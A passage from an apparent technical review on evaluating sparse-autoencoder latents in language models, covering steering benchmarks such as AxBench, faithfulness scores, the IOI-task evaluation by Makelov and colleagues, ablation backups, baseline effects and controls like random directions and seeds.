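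Arad and colleagues tested whether the output score predicts good steering. They generated continuations of 50 prompts and counted how many tokens from a latent's list appeared in each continuation. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all latents, and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Random subsets of the same size showed no significant gain. Filtering by output score also helped within the later layers alone, so the gain doesn't come only from selecting late latents. The test is partly circular because the output score and the count use the same 20 tokens.

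A benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, gives a more independent check. A language model judges each steered reply from 0 to 2 on whether it includes the concept, whether it reads fluently and whether it follows the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the whole score zero. A method can't win by repeating the concept until the reply falls apart. The benchmark covers 500 concepts in each of two layers of Gemma 2 9B:

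| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latents, original run | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE latents, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE latents, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| Difference in means | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| ReFT-r1, which trains a direction for each concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

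Wu and colleagues concluded from the original run that simple baselines beat SAEs. Arad and colleagues report a nearly threefold improvement over that run, but part of it appeared when they reran it without a filter. They suggest that different sampled instructions or an unstable judge may explain that part. Compared with the rerun, the filter multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and by 1.2 at layer 31, which is still a substantial gain for one forward pass per latent.

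The filtered figure also averages over fewer concepts than the others, because a concept drops out if its latent fails the filter. LoRA's average still includes that concept. For someone who needs to steer towards one particular concept, the filter mostly helps by showing in advance that the available latent won't work.

Later work supports choosing latents by their effects. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) found only a weak link between how interpretable SAEs were and how well they steered, with a rank correlation of about 0.3. It then selected latents by how much strengthening each one changed the model's next-token probabilities, regardless of which tokens were affected. This improved steering by an average of 52.5% across three models, compared with selecting latents by output score. Among the latents that steered best, the link with interpretability disappeared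 or became negative.

*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reports that choosing latents by how well their activations track a behaviour works less well. Latents whose directions resembled a trained probe's direction tended to steer about as well as the top-ranked ones, even when their own activations did not rank them highly. A dictionary that splits one concept among several latents would produce this pattern, because each latent would track only part of the behaviour.

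Assessments of SAEs have become less negative as latent selection has improved. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), a partial rebuttal of Wu and colleagues, reports that SAE latents can match LoRA on steering benchmarks when researchers select and label them properly. The early results therefore depended as much on how researchers picked latents as on the dictionaries.

### Keeping and removing the credited parts

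An explanation of an output names the parts that produced it. It has to pass the two checks that Arora and colleagues ran on their circuits. The output should remain when only those parts are kept, and disappear when only those parts are removed. Either check alone can give a misleading result when parts cause the output jointly or redundantly.

Written as a formula, the faithfulness score from the first check is

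F = (y with only the credited parts − y at baseline) / (full y − y at baseline)

A score of 1 is the goal, and higher isn't better. Suppose three units add 6, 1 and −2 to an output whose baseline is zero, so y is 5. Keeping only the first gives F = 6/5 = 1.2, because the two omitted units together lower the output by 1. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) points out that scores rise above 1 when the parts set to baseline suppress the output on balance. Averaging F over many inputs can hide this problem, since scores of 1.2 and 0.8 average to 1.

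A different weakness of the removal check is that removing enough units of any kind destroys an output. The researcher therefore has to show that the rest of the network still works, as CODEC's ablation tests did by measuring accuracy on other classes. Removing the same number of randomly chosen active units gives a useful comparison. It also helps to choose the units on one set of prompts and test them on another, unless the aim is to explain only a single output.

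Even if a decomposition passes both checks, the credited parts may not be the best ones to steer with, because a silent part, such as unit 3 on input A, gets no credit.

### One task, three tests

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) made an early attempt to judge a dictionary on several of these measures at once. They used GPT-2 small and sentences like the one about John and Mary. Earlier work had already traced much of the model's computation on such sentences. Three attributes describe each sentence: the repeated name, the other name, and which of the two comes first.

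Their main idea was to build a reference dictionary from those labels. For each value of each attribute, they averaged the activations over all the sentences with that value and subtracted the overall average. An activation is then roughly the overall average plus three of these vectors, one per attribute. To change a name inside the model, they subtracted the vector for the old name and added the vector for the new one. Where the result was clear, this matched the effect of substituting real activations more than 80% of the time. A simple dictionary can therefore work for this task, so if an SAE fails, it isn't because the task is impossible.

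They then compared SAEs with this reference on three tests:

- For reconstruction, they replaced the activations with the SAE's version. They also did the opposite, leaving in only the average activation and whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct.
- For control, they allowed a small number of latents to change on each sentence and checked whether the model answered as it would with the real activations for the edited sentence. This test ignores what anyone thinks the latents mean.
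- For interpretation, they measured how well each latent's firing matched some combination of the attributes, then checked whether keeping or removing the well-matched latents preserved or damaged performance.

Editing the latents of SAEs trained on sentences from the task could change the order of the names and, to a small extent, the name that wasn't repeated, but this took more edits than with the reference dictionary. SAEs trained on ordinary web text often required edits to 32 or more latents, which sometimes replaced almost everything the SAE had reconstructed.

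As a control, Makelov and colleagues trained SAEs on the task with their dictionary directions frozen at random values. These were much worse for editing than ordinary SAEs trained on the task, and about as good as the SAEs trained on web text. Yet the web-text SAEs had many latents that matched the attributes well, so they would have looked successful on the interpretation test alone.

In one attention head, large signals crowded out small ones. The repeated and unrepeated names affected the head's behaviour about equally, but the vectors for the unrepeated name were slightly longer. Over a wide range of training settings, the SAEs found latents for many of the unrepeated names but few of the repeated ones. When Makelov and colleagues shrank the longer vectors, more latents for the repeated names appeared. We would expect this bias towards longer vectors from training on squared error.

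The original paper acknowledged that its SAEs were not well tuned. *SAEs discover meaningful features in the IOI task* reported that, after a longer search over training settings, SAEs trained on the task came close to the reference dictionary for editing. Newer SAE designs did better than the original one, and sparsity predicted the quality of an SAE's edits better than how much of the model's performance it preserved. So the 2024 scores are better evidence about those particular SAEs than about activations as a fitting target. The finding that a dictionary can pass one test and fail another doesn't depend on the tuning.

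Later benchmarks have addressed two limits of this work. AxBench tests both detection and steering on hundreds of concepts instead of a single task, but without the detailed knowledge of how the model does the task. *Sparse Transformer* builds a network whose MLP layers add up a small set of known vectors on each input, so researchers can compare the learned directions with the true ones instead of with human labels.

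### Failures that look like findings

A latent that detects a concept without affecting anything will have a high held-out score, but steering with it will have no more effect than steering with a random direction. Before concluding that the model ignores the concept, a researcher should also ablate the latent on inputs where it is active and test other latents with similar directions, since the model may use the concept through one of them.

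An intervention can also push the activations to values they never normally take. A push 1.25 times as long as the original vector, and perpendicular to it, leaves the result pointing 51 degrees away from where it started. The model may then behave oddly because of the size of the push, regardless of what its direction means. Typical signs are repetition, a sudden jump in the effect as strength increases, similar effects from unrelated directions, and instability. For example, about a third of the replies in the *Neuron Persona Library* under strong pushes changed when the only difference was which prompts were processed together. Repeating the test at strengths the latent reaches on real text is a good check. Arad and colleagues' output score uses a push well beyond that range, so it is useful as a quick filter but isn't evidence about what the latent normally does.

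Backups cause the opposite mistake, making an important unit look unimportant. Suppose unit 1 has an activation of 5 and a backup computes ReLU(4 − h₁), with the output being their sum:

| Intervention | Unit 1 | Backup | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Remove unit 1 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Remove the backup | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Remove both | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing the units separately lowers the output by 1 and by 0, but removing both lowers it by 5. A joint effect so much larger than the sum of the separate ones is a sign that one unit backs up the other. Holding later units at their original values while removing unit 1 would also reveal its full contribution. A small effect from a single ablation could mean that there is a backup, but it could also mean that the model spreads the computation over many neurons, as Shone and Dunlap found for facts.

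Attributions can change sign with the baseline. If a unit has an activation of 2, an average activation of 4 and a constant gradient of 3, its attribution is 2 × 3 = 6 against zero and (2 − 4) × 3 = −6 against the average. Both are correct, because the unit raised the output, but by less than it usually does. A method that sets negative attributions to zero would keep this unit under the zero baseline and erase it under the average one, and you could not tell from the dictionary fitted afterwards. Computing the attributions with both baselines before fitting the dictionary takes little compute and would reveal such units.

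The choice of baseline also distorts scores for whole dictionaries. Removing a layer hurts performance, and a common measure of an SAE's quality is the share of that lost performance its reconstruction recovers. Suppose a model's loss is 3.0 normally and 3.3 with the SAE inserted. If setting the layer to zero raises the loss to 13, the SAE recovers 97% of the lost performance. If setting the layer to its average raises the loss only to 4, the same SAE recovers 70%. In a comment on a post by Bushnaq, the researcher leogao called figures based on the zero baseline "misleadingly big".

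### Seeds, random directions and a second target

Whatever the purpose of the decomposition, one useful control is to train the dictionary with more than one random seed. In the astronomy model, the seed alone could determine whether a dictionary matched a simple difference in means. It helps to report the result for the worst seed as well as the average.

Testing random directions of the same length shows how much of a latent's effect comes from the size of the change rather than its direction. A useless latent will have a larger effect than a single random direction half the time, but it will have a larger effect than all of 19 random directions only one time in 20. If the researcher picked the latent because it had the largest effect of 100, it should be compared with the best of 100 random directions, on prompts that weren't used to make the selection. Makelov and colleagues apply the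 same idea to a whole SAE with their frozen dictionaries.

The most direct way to test the choice of target is to fit a second dictionary to a different quantity from the same layer, with the same data, size and sparsity. Without this control, a good result might only show that the layer is easy to decompose. *Sparse Transformer* compares an SAE fitted to an MLP layer's output with a transcoder for the same layer. The transcoder's final error was 3.8 times lower, and its directions were 52.6% closer to the true vectors by average cosine similarity. This supports fitting the computation rather than the activations, but the layer suited the transcoder, since a layer that adds up a few fixed vectors already works much like one.

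The model's own neurons are a third baseline, and they need no further training. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". If a latent fires on the same inputs as an existing neuron and writes nearly the same vector, it adds little, however well the dictionary scores on the other tests.
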